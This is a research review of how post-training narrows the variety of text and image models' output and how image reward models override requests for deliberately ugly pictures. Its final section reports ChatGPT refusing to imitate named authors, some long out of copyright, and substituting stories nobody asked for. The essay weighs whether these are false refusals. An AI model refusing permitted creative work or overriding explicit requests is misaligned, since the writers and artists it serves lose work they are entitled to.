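A second measure, how much more predictable a sentence becomes given the preceding story, held up better with the independent scorer. On the *New Yorker* stories, the preceding text added 1.31 to the average log probability of each token in the authors' sentences, and between 1.73 and 1.93 in the models' sentences. The models' sentences therefore followed more closely from the preceding text, as one would expect in stories that avoid plot twists.

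Self-scoring is the right way to test whether tuning concentrates a model's choices. In 18 of 22 comparisons between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, the tuned model had significantly lower surprisal on its own writing. This fits the sharpening in Zhang and colleagues' formula, though the comparisons don't separate the effects of preference training from those of instruction tuning. The effect isn't inevitable, since the gap with human writers barely widened for Mistral Small and Llama 3.1 8B.

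The gap explains very little about quality. The study scored the passages with a reward model trained on experts' preferences, and surprisal correlated only weakly with those scores, at 0.07 for the authors and 0.11 for the models. Even the higher figure corresponds to about 1 per cent of the variation in the rankings. In about a third of the tests, quality peaked when surprisal was high but not extreme. This is plausible, since a sentence can be surprising because it is a brilliant plot turn or because it is nonsense.

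*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) gives another reason not to equate surprisal with ideas. As uncertainty about the next token increased, differences in meaning between responses grew nearly three times as steeply in tuned models as in base models. Some of a base model's extra unpredictability seems to change the wording without changing the meaning.

### Which training stage removes the variety

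Preference training is only one of the stages that make a model's writing more uniform. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed two versions of Olmo 3, an open model, through each stage. They generated 16 responses to every prompt and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The figures below show this variety as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over 15 sets of tasks ranging from summaries and mathematics to stories.

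| Version | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Final reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Think learned mainly from reasoning examples written by two other models, and it had lost most of its variety before preference training began. The examples for Instruct came from more sources, so it had more variety left to lose in preference training. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in poems by Tulu 3. Variety fell from 45.4 per cent in the base model to 20.8 per cent after instruction tuning, then to 10.8 per cent after preference training. Instruction tuning removed more variety than preference training did, though preference training roughly halved what remained.

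The results of Karouzos and colleagues for story prompts illustrate why developers accept this loss of variety. The base model's 16 stories amounted to about 6.9 distinct stories, compared with about 2.6 for the finished models. Yet an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. Other versions of Olmo 3 skipped instruction tuning and preference training and went straight to reinforcement learning. They kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but their stories were preferred to the base model's only about half the time.

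In the Think version, the variety of wording in stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on the researchers' scale, while the variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A writer could easily miss this loss, because any one story may have a rich vocabulary and look fresh. The sameness is visible only to someone who reads several stories, such as a teacher marking homework or an editor reading submissions.

### How alike current models are

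If different companies' models learned from much the same text, they probably began with many of the same likely responses, and sharpening would make those responses more likely in all of them. To test for this, Jiang and colleagues gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. They scored similarity of meaning on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, though both belonged to the Qwen family.

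*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which is about 0.11. But two responses to the same request share a subject and a format even when their ideas are completely different. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs with different ideas typically score about 0.7, and that 20 to 32 per cent of them pass 0.8. Pairs of ordinary responses to the same request pass 0.8 two to three times as often. Some real sameness therefore remains, but much less than Jiang and colleagues' comparison suggested.

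Researchers asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5 per cent of the 750 responses compared it to a river. The rest contained dozens of other comparisons, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. Time drew some of the least varied responses of the 12 subjects they tried, so metaphors about most other subjects are probably less predictable.

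Nobody knows how many people would also have chosen the river, which has been a standard image of time since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by collecting responses online, but left them out because they suspected that most were AI-generated. Without a human comparison, the 80 per cent figure shows that the models agree with one another, but not that they are less original than people. It also doesn't show why they agree. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or training on text from other models as possible explanations.

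### When tuned models offer more choice

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counted differences only among responses that met a standard of quality, because variety is of little use to a writer if most of it is unreadable. By this measure, preference-tuned models offered more variety than base models. Their good responses repeated one another more often than those of models with only instruction tuning, but they produced enough additional good responses to make up for the repetition.

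For example, suppose a base model writes 16 stories, each with a different plot, but only three are worth reading. A tuned model writes 16 stories that are all worth reading, but they share five plots. The base model's stories are far more varied, but the tuned model gives the writer five usable plots instead of three.

The result depends heavily on the standard used to judge quality. A judge favoring familiar text would reject some of the strangest work as bad, which would count most against the base model. The size of the trade-off between diversity and quality also differs between models. In a preliminary test for *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), the base version of a small Llama 3 model was 3.15 times as diverse as the tuned version, while the tuned version scored 5.95 times as high for quality. The paper proposes combining the two models,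 using the base model for variety and the tuned one to keep the text readable.

### Asking a finished model for more variety

Writers can recover some variety with a better prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor. In the most effective one, they told each model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and one measure of variety across all the models' responses more than tripled. Among responses that expressed a clear idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. The persona seems to have spread the responses more evenly across ideas and varied their wording, without clearly adding new ideas.

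Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, changes what the writer asks for. For the murderer's last lines, it would work like this:

1. The novelist asks for five possible endings instead of one, each with an estimate of its probability.
2. She adds that every ending should have a probability below 10 per cent, which steers the model away from its favourites.
3. She chooses one, or asks for five more.

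A model asked for one ending tends to give the most typical one, while a model asked for a range of endings tends to give a typical range, which is much closer to what the base model learned. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) supports this explanation. It traces the problem to how tuned models choose a single answer. Their choice can be almost the same every time, even when the same model can accurately describe the full spread of answers.

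In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in creative writing as asking for one piece at a time. With the tuned version of Tulu 3, the method kept about 67 per cent of the base model's variety in poems, while ordinary requests kept 24 per cent. People also rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One at a time | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
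|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list gave almost all of the gain, so a comedian could leave out the probabilities and lose little. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories.

The method has drawbacks. The writer has five drafts to read, and the simplest version lowered quality, more so with smaller models. Quality also falls if the writer asks for too many pieces at once. More elaborate versions, such as asking the model to reason first, improved quality with the larger models. However, an AI judge scored the quality, so the human ratings show only that the pieces were more different, not that they were better.

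Zhang and colleagues found that the method did not make models less safe. This is further evidence that sameness and refusals are largely separate problems. A novelist can use the method to get five unusual endings, but it probably won't get the model to write a scene that it refuses to write.

Another option is to change how the model picks each word. Raising the temperature setting makes the probabilities more even, and in the three-endings example, a temperature of 2 would exactly restore the original 50, 30 and 20 per cent. But real models apply temperature to one token at a time, so raising it also makes nonsense more likely. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, which drops the least likely tokens to keep high-temperature text coherent, but 81 per cent of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.7. They concluded that developers also need to change the training. Schaeffer and colleagues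 object that no one had shown that min-p increases variety, so its failure isn't evidence against other methods that don't change the training.

### Rewarding variety in training

Developers can build variety into preference training itself. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) does this by changing which examples the model learns from. The developer generates many responses to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. Ordinary preference training uses the highest-scoring response as the good example and a low-scoring one as the bad example. The new method instead uses the rarest response among those that score above a set threshold as the good example, and the most common low-scoring response as the bad one.

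In a story-writing test with a small Llama model, this produced 35.1 per cent more unique words than the standard tuned version, with a slightly higher quality score, when rarity was defined by the model's own probabilities. The gain was 15.7 per cent when rarity was defined by counting rare words, and only 2 per cent when an AI judge chose the unusual responses. Loosening the threshold increases variety but lowers quality, so the developer still has to balance the two. The number of unique words is also a weak measure of originality, since Olmo 3's vocabulary grew while its stories became more alike.

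*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* instead changes the objective by dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so a good but rare outcome counts for more. The trained model should then choose outcomes in proportion to their rewards. If three endings scored 5, 4 and 3, they would get about 42, 33 and 25 per cent of the probability, whereas maximising average reward with no penalty would give the first ending all of it.

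*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) starts earlier, with the base model, and trains it on more creative writing. It then adds part of the change that ordinary tuning had made to the original base model's parameters, and follows this with reinforcement learning. It adds only part of the change because the model needs enough of the tuning to follow instructions, but too much would undo the gain in variety.

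All of these methods require a way to tell which unusual responses are good, and a reward model trained on ordinary ratings does this poorly. Developers could instead train it on professional writers' edits, which might improve its scores, though they would still reflect the taste of a particular group of writers.

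## Image models that beautify what an artist asked to be ugly

Reward models have the same trouble with unusual pictures as with unusual prose. In *An AI-Driven Experiment Challenging the Limits of Aesthetics*, Cabrera wrote a prompt for a poster with illegible type, no visual hierarchy and colours that "hurt the eyes". Because the request is anti-aesthetic, a handsome poster would be the wrong answer even if many people liked it. Other artists have more serious reasons for deliberate ugliness. The Dadaists used it to respond to the First World War.

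Guo and colleagues tested whether image generators follow requests for ugly images, and whether reward models can identify the images that fit those requests. Several generators often made the picture attractive anyway, and the reward model HPSv3 usually scored the prettier image higher, even when it fitted the request less well.

### How an image reward model learns from pairs

An image reward model takes a picture, usually with its prompt, and gives it a score. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, built theirs as follows:

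1. Several generators made images from the same prompt, and the researchers put the images in pairs. Some pairs included a real photograph.
2. Between 9 and 19 people looked at each pair and chose the image they preferred.
3. A model that processes images and text together learned to give the preferred image a higher score.

The scores predict how likely people are to prefer image A to image B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

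Here *r<sub>A</sub>* and *r<sub>B</sub>* are the two scores. If they are 12 and 10, the formula predicts that people will choose A 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the raters' choice, which is 0.13 if the chosen image scores two points higher than the other and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. HPSv3 also gives each score an uncertainty, to limit the effect of doubtful ratings.

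The score mixes how well an image fits its prompt with how good it looks. Ma and colleagues told raters to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics, and warned them, "do not only consider the text and image correlation". If a prompt asked for a blurred street, a rater could follow these instructions and still choose a sharp picture. Raters also worked fast, taking about 10 and 6 seconds on average in the two sample pairs that Ma and colleagues describe. That speed probably favours pictures that are attractive at first glance.

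### How unusual taste drops out of the data

To join the pool, candidates had to agree with a panel of 20 professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. This keeps out careless raters, but also anyone who consistently prefers the harsher picture. Guo and colleagues object that the pool was young, with 89 per cent of raters aged between 18 and 40. But there is no evidence that older people would rate blurry images more favourably, so the entry test and the filtering after it probably matter more than age.

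A rule like HPSv3's 95 per cent threshold for raters' agreement can remove almost all trace of a minority taste from the training data. Suppose that one viewer in five prefers the blurred version of a certain kind of scene, and that a developer keeps a pair only if ten raters all agree. The sharp version wins unanimously in about 11 per cent of such pairs (0.8¹⁰), and the blurred version in about one in ten million. The developer discards nearly nine pairs in ten, and the sharp image wins practically all the rest, so the reward model learns from data with almost no evidence that anyone prefers blur.

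Ma and colleagues' rule was slightly looser than this, since a pair on which eight of nine raters agreed had a confidence of 98 per cent. But the training label gives only the winner, so it still left out the ninth rater's preference.

*Human Preference Score v2* (2023) found that raters agree less when the generators they are comparing are close in quality, so many split votes are just close calls, and there is good reason to filter them out. Others reflect real differences in taste. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 study of an online photography contest by Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin, in which the photographs that most divided voters tended to be unconventional. A filter that considers only agreement can't separate such photographs from the close calls.

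The rule applied only to Ma and colleagues' newly rated pairs, about 652,000 of the 1.52 million in HPSv3's training data, so some disagreement remained in the data. Another 250,000 pairs came from an older dataset, after a separate model had selected suitable pairs, and the other 620,000 came from two public datasets and the choices of Midjourney users.

Averaging users' ratings can cause problems even without a filter. *The rise of opinionated models* (Breunig, 2025) quotes the team behind the image generator Flux Krea, which imagines one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who loves minimalist drawing. A developer could easily satisfy either user by training on that person's ratings, but merging the two sets produces a preference too weak in both directions to please anyone. The team still recommends large, mixed datasets for anatomy and lettering, which have right answers.

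### How developers use the score

Developers tune an image generator in much the same way as a text model, adjusting it so that higher-scoring images become more likely.

A score can also shape images without any retraining. Ma and colleagues used HPSv3 to choose the best of several candidates, mixed the winner with noise, generated new images from it and repeated the process. *NoiseTilt* (2026) describes how to steer an image towards a higher score during generation. Other methods rewrite the user's prompt. In *POET* (2025), a rewriter designed to make images more beautiful sometimes weakened the match between image and text.

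*NoiseTilt* and *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (November 2026) both rely on the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a 2022 scorer that rates pictures from 1 to 10. The predictor takes only the image as input, so it can't distinguish requested blur from accidental blur. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* adds a check against the prompt. An image that is too far from the prompt gets no reward, and one that passes gets a higher reward if it is prettier than the image from the user's original wording. This should stop a generator from replacing a cat with a sunset, but it protects a request for a blurry cat much less, because a sharp cat may well pass the check and then get a higher reward.

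### Three hundred requests for bad pictures

Guo and colleagues began with 300 captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. For each caption, they picked two to four of 12 visual qualities, such as lighting, colour and detail, from the rating guidelines of another reward model. They then gave a language model the guidelines' descriptions of bad work and had it rewrite the caption as a request for those faults. One prompt was for a blurry cat with noise and distortion.

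Ten generators made one image from each original caption and another from its anti-aesthetic version. A language model, whose judgements agreed well with those of human raters, chose the image that better fitted the anti-aesthetic version. A generator succeeded if the chosen image was the one made from that version. This test is lenient, since even a slight advantage counts. The last two columns below give average HPSv3 scores, both measured against the original caption, as a guide to how conventionally attractive the images were.

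| Generator | Success | Score of ordinary images | Score of anti-aesthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 99% | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| Flux Krea | 78% | 12.1 | 7.7 |
| SD3.5M-GenEval | 72% | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| SDXL | 72% | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| SD3.5M | 71% | 11.7 | 6.5 |
| SD3.5M-PickScore | 69% | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| PrefFlux | 60% | 13.0 | 10.2 |
| Playground | 58% | 11.3 | 7.1 |
| Flux Dev | 56% | 12.2 | 9.1 |
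| DanceFlux | 36% | 13.9 | 12.8 |

DanceFlux, a version of Flux Dev tuned heavily for preference, is the clearest case of beautifying. Its success rate was 20 points below Flux Dev's, and its images that were meant to be ugly scored higher than Flux Dev's ordinary ones. Playground also did significantly worse than SDXL, which Guo and colleagues treat as its base model.

Preference tuning did not always do this. SD3.5M-PickScore's success rate was only 2 points lower than that of the untuned SD3.5M, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.57). The tuned model still followed requests for faults less fully. They lowered its score by 2.8 points, about half the 5.2-point drop for the untuned model. PrefFlux, also tuned for preference, did slightly better than Flux Dev.

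Flux Krea did best in the Flux family even though its makers also tuned it on preferences. Guo and colleagues suggest that its makers tuned it more lightly, starting from a version without earlier alignment, or that aiming at a narrower taste preserved some flexibility. Google's Nano Banana succeeded almost every time, so image models can produce ugly pictures on request. Extra training in following instructions improved SD3.5M-GenEval by less than 2 points.

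These requests are cruder than most artists' would be, because they combine faults chosen at random from a list. A photographer who wants motion blur usually doesn't want other faults in the picture.

The weaker generators might simply have been bad at producing such images from scratch. To check, the researchers had Flux Krea and DanceFlux rework successful anti-aesthetic images by Nano Banana under the same request. HPSv3 scores rose by 2.2 points with Flux Krea and 3.1 with DanceFlux, so both cleaned up the images. Regenerating an image may remove some roughness however the model was tuned, but DanceFlux's larger increase fits its other results.

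### Which image the reward models scored higher

Guo and colleagues then gave reward models the anti-aesthetic request and both images. They counted how often each model gave the higher score to the image that the language model had judged a better fit, excluding ties. The last column comes from Ma and colleagues, who measured how closely each scorer's ranking of 11 generators matched people's ranking, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

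| Scorer | Chose the image that fitted the request | Match with people's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 97% | not tested |
| CLIP | 91% | 0.30 |
| PickScore | 85% | 0.81 |
| ImageReward | 76% | 0.77 |
| HPSv2 | 57% | 0.87 |
| HPSv3 | 38% | 0.94 |

BLIP and CLIP learned to match images with text and had no preference training. Their success shows that the requests were not too complicated to recognise. HPSv3 did worse than guessing, often by a wide margin. The conference poster by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) reports that HPSv3 gave the "clean-but-wrong" image a lead of 5.9 points, which by the formula above means that more than 99 per cent of people would choose that image.

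The scorers that best predict general preference tended to do worst with anti-aesthetic requests. Five scorers are too few to establish a rule, and the two studies used slightly different versions of CLIP and HPSv2. But the pattern makes sense if people usually prefer clean images and good predictors learn to rate them higher.

HPSv3's makers wanted it to predict overall preference, and Guo and colleagues agree that its behaviour reflects this aim and is not a technical failure. The problem arises when a developer uses the score to tune a generator that is supposed to follow instructions.

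Mistakes by the language model that labelled the pairs can't explain the result. Even if it had mislabelled one pair in ten, and every mistake had counted against HPSv3, HPSv3's true accuracy would still be only 48 per cent.

### Angry, fearful and sad faces

Guo and colleagues also tested the scorers on faces that differed, as far as possible, only in emotion. They used Nano Banana to generate happy faces and edit them into sad, angry and fearful ones. They then gave each scorer a prompt describing the negative emotion, and counted the scorer as correct if it scored the matching face above the happy one.

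| Scorer | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

One face on the poster scored 14.6 when happy, 12.8 when sad, 11.4 when angry and 10.6 when fearful.

A weakness of the design is that the happy face was always the original and the others were always edits, so any damage from editing would have lowered only the negative faces' scores. Starting with angry faces and editing them to look happy would show how much editing affects the scores. A bias against negative emotion is still plausible, because Taylor and colleagues report that entries to the photography contest tended to get lower ratings when the theme was something like fear.

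The generators varied more. Guo and colleagues wrote prompts that were neutral except for a single mention of an emotion, and used BLIP to score how well the resulting face showed it. DanceFlux scored 0.27 for anger and 0.61 for happiness, while Flux Dev scored about 0.5 for both. Nano Banana did better with anger (0.84) than with happiness (0.60). PrefFlux scored higher than Flux Dev on fear (0.63 to 0.50), despite its preference tuning. Heavy tuning seems to have made DanceFlux bad at anger, but these results don't show that image generators generally avoid anger. Earlier research found that they tended to produce negative emotion.

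The same tendency can spoil a picture meant as protest. Guo and colleagues prompted DanceFlux and Flux Krea for 100 pairs of images on subjects such as war, pollution and censorship. In their anti-war example, DanceFlux produced a clean picture with a feeling of warmth, which scored 15.0 on HPSv3, higher than the versions from the other four generators. According to the poster, DanceFlux scored higher on HPSv3 in 20 out of 20 pairs.

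The researchers declined to score how critical each image is, because they thought that would be too subjective, and published the images for readers to judge. That is sensible, but their claim that DanceFlux "sanitizes" social criticism therefore rests mainly on their own reading of the images. Playground followed anti-aesthetic requests poorly but handled the anti-war prompt well, so the two abilities don't always go together.

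### Photographs and famous paintings

Artists also want blur and distortion outside researchers' experiments. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 real photographs whose makers had chosen such effects, and the poster shows a painterly blur and some ghostly horses with scores far below zero.

In a small test of famous artworks, including *The Scream*, a language model wrote a plain factual caption for each work before it was scored. Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* scored 1.73 on the reward model HPSv3. Nano Banana's ordinary images averaged 12.1 with a standard deviation of 3.0, so the Matisse was about three and a half standard deviations below their average. In a separate test of about 10,000 paintings, some reward models scored the art below the output of early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4.

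HPSv3 was trained mostly on generated images and photographs, so its scores for paintings may mean very little. Guo and colleagues argue that a generator tuned on these scores will still learn to avoid anything that looks like a Matisse, even if the scores are low only because the training data included few paintings. This is a good argument about the effect on generators, but in making it they concede that the tests are weak evidence of a bias against difficult art in particular.

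Taylor and colleagues found a different bias in the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which helped select the training images for early versions of Stable Diffusion. They used it to score 81,444 works from the online encyclopaedia WikiArt and counted how many reached 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. Of 214 Parisian street scenes by Edouard Cortès, 208 reached it. Only one of 762 works by Picasso did, and none of 479 by Dalí. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached even 6.

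The predictor gave only 177 of 249,351 images from New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art a score of 6.5 or higher. Nearly all of the 177 were paintings, prints or photographs by Western or Japanese artists, and none showed African, Islamic or Egyptian work. However, many of the museum's older works are objects, which the predictor scored from photographs. Taylor and colleagues accept that higher scores for flat, figurative pictures may explain part of the gap.

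The predictor's training helps to explain which images it scores highly. About 60 per cent of its training images came from the photography contest, which had around 210 votes per picture. Most of the others were AI-generated images rated by 294 enthusiasts, usually with one vote per image. Christoph Schuhmann, who founded LAION and built the predictor, gave the datasets equal weight because the results suited his "subjective taste". Training used the average vote for each photograph, which discarded the contest data on how much voters disagreed.

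Ma and colleagues thought the same predictor favoured oil paintings too strongly, so they trained a replacement on 20,000 images to choose photographs for HPSv3's data. The old predictor may therefore overrate traditional paintings while HPSv3 underrates paintings generally. *ArtiMuse* (2026) describes a more careful method, which rates images on seven dimensions and uses separate principles for calligraphy and ink art, but combines the ratings into one score with fixed weights.

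Li (2026), in *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, compares preference tuning to the Paris Salon of the 1860s, whose jury rejected new kinds of painting. Li thinks a better reward model would not help, and that artists should instead give the model a constraint to work within. The comparison captures how a jury can mistake novelty for incompetence, but juries also reject many bad paintings, which are largely forgotten. Li also presents the suppression of new movements as built into preference tuning, yet Flux Krea's results suggest that much depends on whose preferences a developer uses and how heavily the developer weights them.

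### Reversed alignment

Guo and colleagues worry that users will adapt to the model's taste, a process they call reversed alignment. It can happen in private, when an artist asks for grief or decay, gets a glossy picture, and gradually accepts that good output looks like this. It can also happen in public, when polished images fill people's feeds and viewers start to expect them. The viewers' ratings then train the next generation of models.

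Each step is plausible, but the experiments tested models and did not follow artists over time. Other evidence suggests that many users resist. Taylor and colleagues cite studies in which artists enjoyed the glitches of image generators and criticised the growing realism of newer ones. Breunig quotes the Krea team as saying that users fight the "AI Look" with heavy prompting and even by training models further.

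People who resist the beautified look have already noticed it. Reversed alignment is more likely among beginners, who have less work of their own to compare the results with. Researchers could test this by giving one group of students a generator like DanceFlux and another group a generator that follows anti-aesthetic requests, then comparing the groups' hand drawings a year later.

### Value capture

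Guo and colleagues take their other philosophical argument from *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024). The paper opens with two friends of Nguyen's relative who, on holiday, refused to go to the opera because it wouldn't add enough steps to their Fitbits, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goals. Nguyen defines value capture as what happens when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the simplified version takes over their reasoning. Simple measures take over because they are easy to think with and to justify to others. People then stop adjusting their values to their own experience and instead take them, in Nguyen's phrase, "off the rack".

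A reward score greatly simplifies the rich value of beauty. Guo and colleagues argue that using the score changes the goal from making beautiful images to making high-scoring ones, and that it replaces judgements users should make themselves.

The first part of this argument fits developers well, since a research team can report a higher score as progress without asking whether the pictures are better. Some teams take precautions. *NoiseTilt* tested its images with four scorers it had not optimised for, two of which measure how well an image matches its text.

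The argument fits artists less well. A Fitbit's owner sees the number and starts to want a higher one, but an artist using a generator never sees the HPSv3 score. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen describes the simplified version of a value as "typically quantified", so a visible number may not be essential. A constant supply of polished images might simplify an artist's idea of good work without one. Value capture would then be one way reversed alignment could happen, and it needs the same evidence. The generator itself can't undergo value capture in Nguyen's sense, because it had no richer values to begin with.

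### Whether a pleasing default is a good enough answer

Developers can reply that a pleasing default serves most users. Someone who wants a picture of a cat for a birthday card probably won't mention focus or lighting, and a reward model is a reasonable guide to what they would like. Guo and colleagues agree that a system may favour general taste by default, provided that it follows a user's explicit request for something else.

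A default is for cases in which the user has left something open, so it doesn't justify beautifying an image that the user explicitly asked to be ugly. People who type a single word like "dark" or "blurry" sometimes don't fully mean it and would be happier with a mild version. That is much harder to believe of a request like one in *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), which describes a "heavy, nauseating blur" and lists sharp focus and a cheerful atmosphere among the things to avoid.

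A better defence is that developers have to give up some obedience to prompts to make a model's default images more attractive. DanceFlux's ordinary images scored 1.7 points higher than Flux Dev's, but its success with anti-aesthetic requests was 20 points lower. If hardly anyone wants ugly pictures, a developer might reasonably accept that trade-off.

The other generators show that this trade-off is often unnecessary. Nano Banana's and Flux Krea's ordinary images scored 12.1, almost the same as Flux Dev's, yet both followed anti-aesthetic requests far more often than Flux Dev did. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* calls Flux Krea "opinionated" and reports that it still matched one of the company's closed models in tests of human preference. The conflict may be real at the highest levels of polish, since the three generators whose ordinary images scored 13 or more had success rates of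 69, 60 and 36 per cent.

Artists can partly counter this beautification with negative guidance, which steers a generator away from listed qualities such as sharpness or harmony. Guo and colleagues found that it sometimes worked better than Nano Banana but needed careful adjustment for each image, whereas most people who want a bleak picture would reasonably expect to get one by asking.

Developers could also score prompt fit and beauty separately, rather than combining them as HPSv3 does. They could check an image against the request with a matcher such as BLIP, and use a beauty score only to choose between images that fit equally well. If the prompt asked for a blurry cat, a blurry image would then rank above a sharp one. A personal reward model would go further by learning what one particular artist likes.

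Taylor and colleagues would abandon the general beauty score. They want developers to measure specific qualities, such as photorealism, and present the results as descriptions rather than judgments of merit. An illustrator could then look for a generator with a low photorealism score, which would probably count against it now.

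## Requests to imitate a named author or artist

A novelist who asks a model to write a murderer's monologue in the style of a living author has given a clear instruction, just as an illustrator does when asking for a blurred picture. But the novelist's request also affects the living author, who has reason to hope that the model will ignore it.

A writer's request for a passage in a named author's style may be harmless. Writers have always learned by copying one another, and she may want the passage only as an exercise. The author she names may have spent thirty years developing the style that earns him a living. He loses nothing if she throws the exercise away, but he could lose readers if hundreds of people publish novels in his voice. Some people do publish imitations. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, mention a fantasy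 novel published with an AI prompt still in the text, asking for another writer's style.

Imitation can hurt writers even when no money is involved. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, studied more than 500,000 ChatGPT conversations and found that over a third involved generating fiction, including a good deal of fan fiction. They describe a fan fiction writer, herself borrowing from someone else's work, who had released a chapter every two weeks for years. When she learned that a devoted reader was putting each chapter into ChatGPT to get a version of the next, she called it "insulting and violating".

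### What changed in ChatGPT in July 2026

In July 2026 ChatGPT started refusing requests to imitate named authors, which it had accepted a few weeks earlier. The fullest account is The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026). On 15 July the research outlet No Latency published an audit in which ChatGPT refused to imitate living authors but still imitated dead ones, including some who had died recently. When the technology site Ars Technica ran its own test on 27 July, ChatGPT refused to imitate dead authors too.

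ChatGPT usually offers a substitute when asked to imitate a named author. When Ars Technica asked for an opening scene in Stephen King's style, it said it couldn't closely imitate him and proposed an original piece about small-town dread. In *Copyright win*, Hajdari (2026) reports that a request to imitate John Steinbeck produced a similar refusal, followed by a 750-word story about the Depression that the tester hadn't asked for. In Engadget's *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles*, the chatbot declined to copy Agatha Christie but supplied a mystery with qualities she is known for. Engadget's writer thought the refusal was "just a disclaimer and not a hard no".

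A writer who wants only a mood may therefore lose very little, but one who wants a close pastiche gets something more generic. Hajdari notes that the early results often read flatter than the originals. The chatbot does disclose the change, unlike a model that softens a scene without saying so.

Reports disagree about dead authors. Some of the disagreement is a matter of timing, because Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author*, describes Dickens and Hemingway as still allowed on the strength of No Latency's earlier audit. Keverenge's own test found that ChatGPT would rewrite the opening of the *Odyssey* in the manner of Shakespeare or Marlowe but not of King. A Polish test, Spider's Web's *Chciałam tekst jak od Sapkowskiego czy Miłosza. ChatGPT* (2026), added a living fantasy writer and a dead poet. The tests made after the change gave these results:

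| Author | Died | ChatGPT's response |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen King | living | declined |
| Andrzej Sapkowski | living | declined |
| Czesław Miłosz | 2004 | declined |
| Agatha Christie | 1976 | declined, citing copyright |
| John Steinbeck | 1968 | declined |
| Ernest Hemingway | 1961 | declined |
| Charles Dickens | 1870 | declined |
| William Shakespeare | 1616 | imitated |
| Christopher Marlowe | 1593 | imitated |

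The Next Web concludes that OpenAI extended its refusals from living authors to any author whose work is still in copyright. That fits every row except Dickens, whose books have been out of copyright for about a century. The Dickens refusal may be an error, since models often answer the same borderline request differently on different days. Journalists ran each test only once, so the exact boundary remains uncertain.

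OpenAI did not respond to Ars Technica's request for comment. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells the model to respect creators and their intellectual property, but the examples are about song lyrics and paywalled articles. The Next Web found no written rule on prose style in the December version either. A novelist who had read the Spec closely could not have predicted the change. It is also hard to say whether these are false refusals, because "respect creators" could cover almost anything.

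The most likely motive for ChatGPT's restriction on imitating named authors is legal caution, as OpenAI is defending several copyright suits by authors. Jonás G. (2026), in *Ya no se puede jugar a imitar a autores con ChatGPT*, calls the restriction a matter of legal survival, and it was still in place when that article appeared in late August. SAYS's *You Can No Longer Ask ChatGPT To Write Like Famous Writers* reports that it also covers some Malaysian writers, such as Ahadiat Akashah, so it is not limited to authors famous in English. Users who had built their work around named styles were annoyed. One wrote on Reddit that before the change "I got exactly what I wanted".

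### How other models treat named styles

In its audit, No Latency asked five chatbots to imitate living authors. ChatGPT and Perplexity refused and offered something else. Claude and Microsoft's Copilot complied but added caveats about originality, and Google's Gemini complied without any. According to Keverenge, Perplexity was the strictest and refused to imitate dead authors as well. The audit collected only 35 responses, about seven per chatbot, so it can't show how consistently each one behaves. It does show that the companies had no common rule, since in July a writer could get a pastiche from Gemini that ChatGPT had refused to write.

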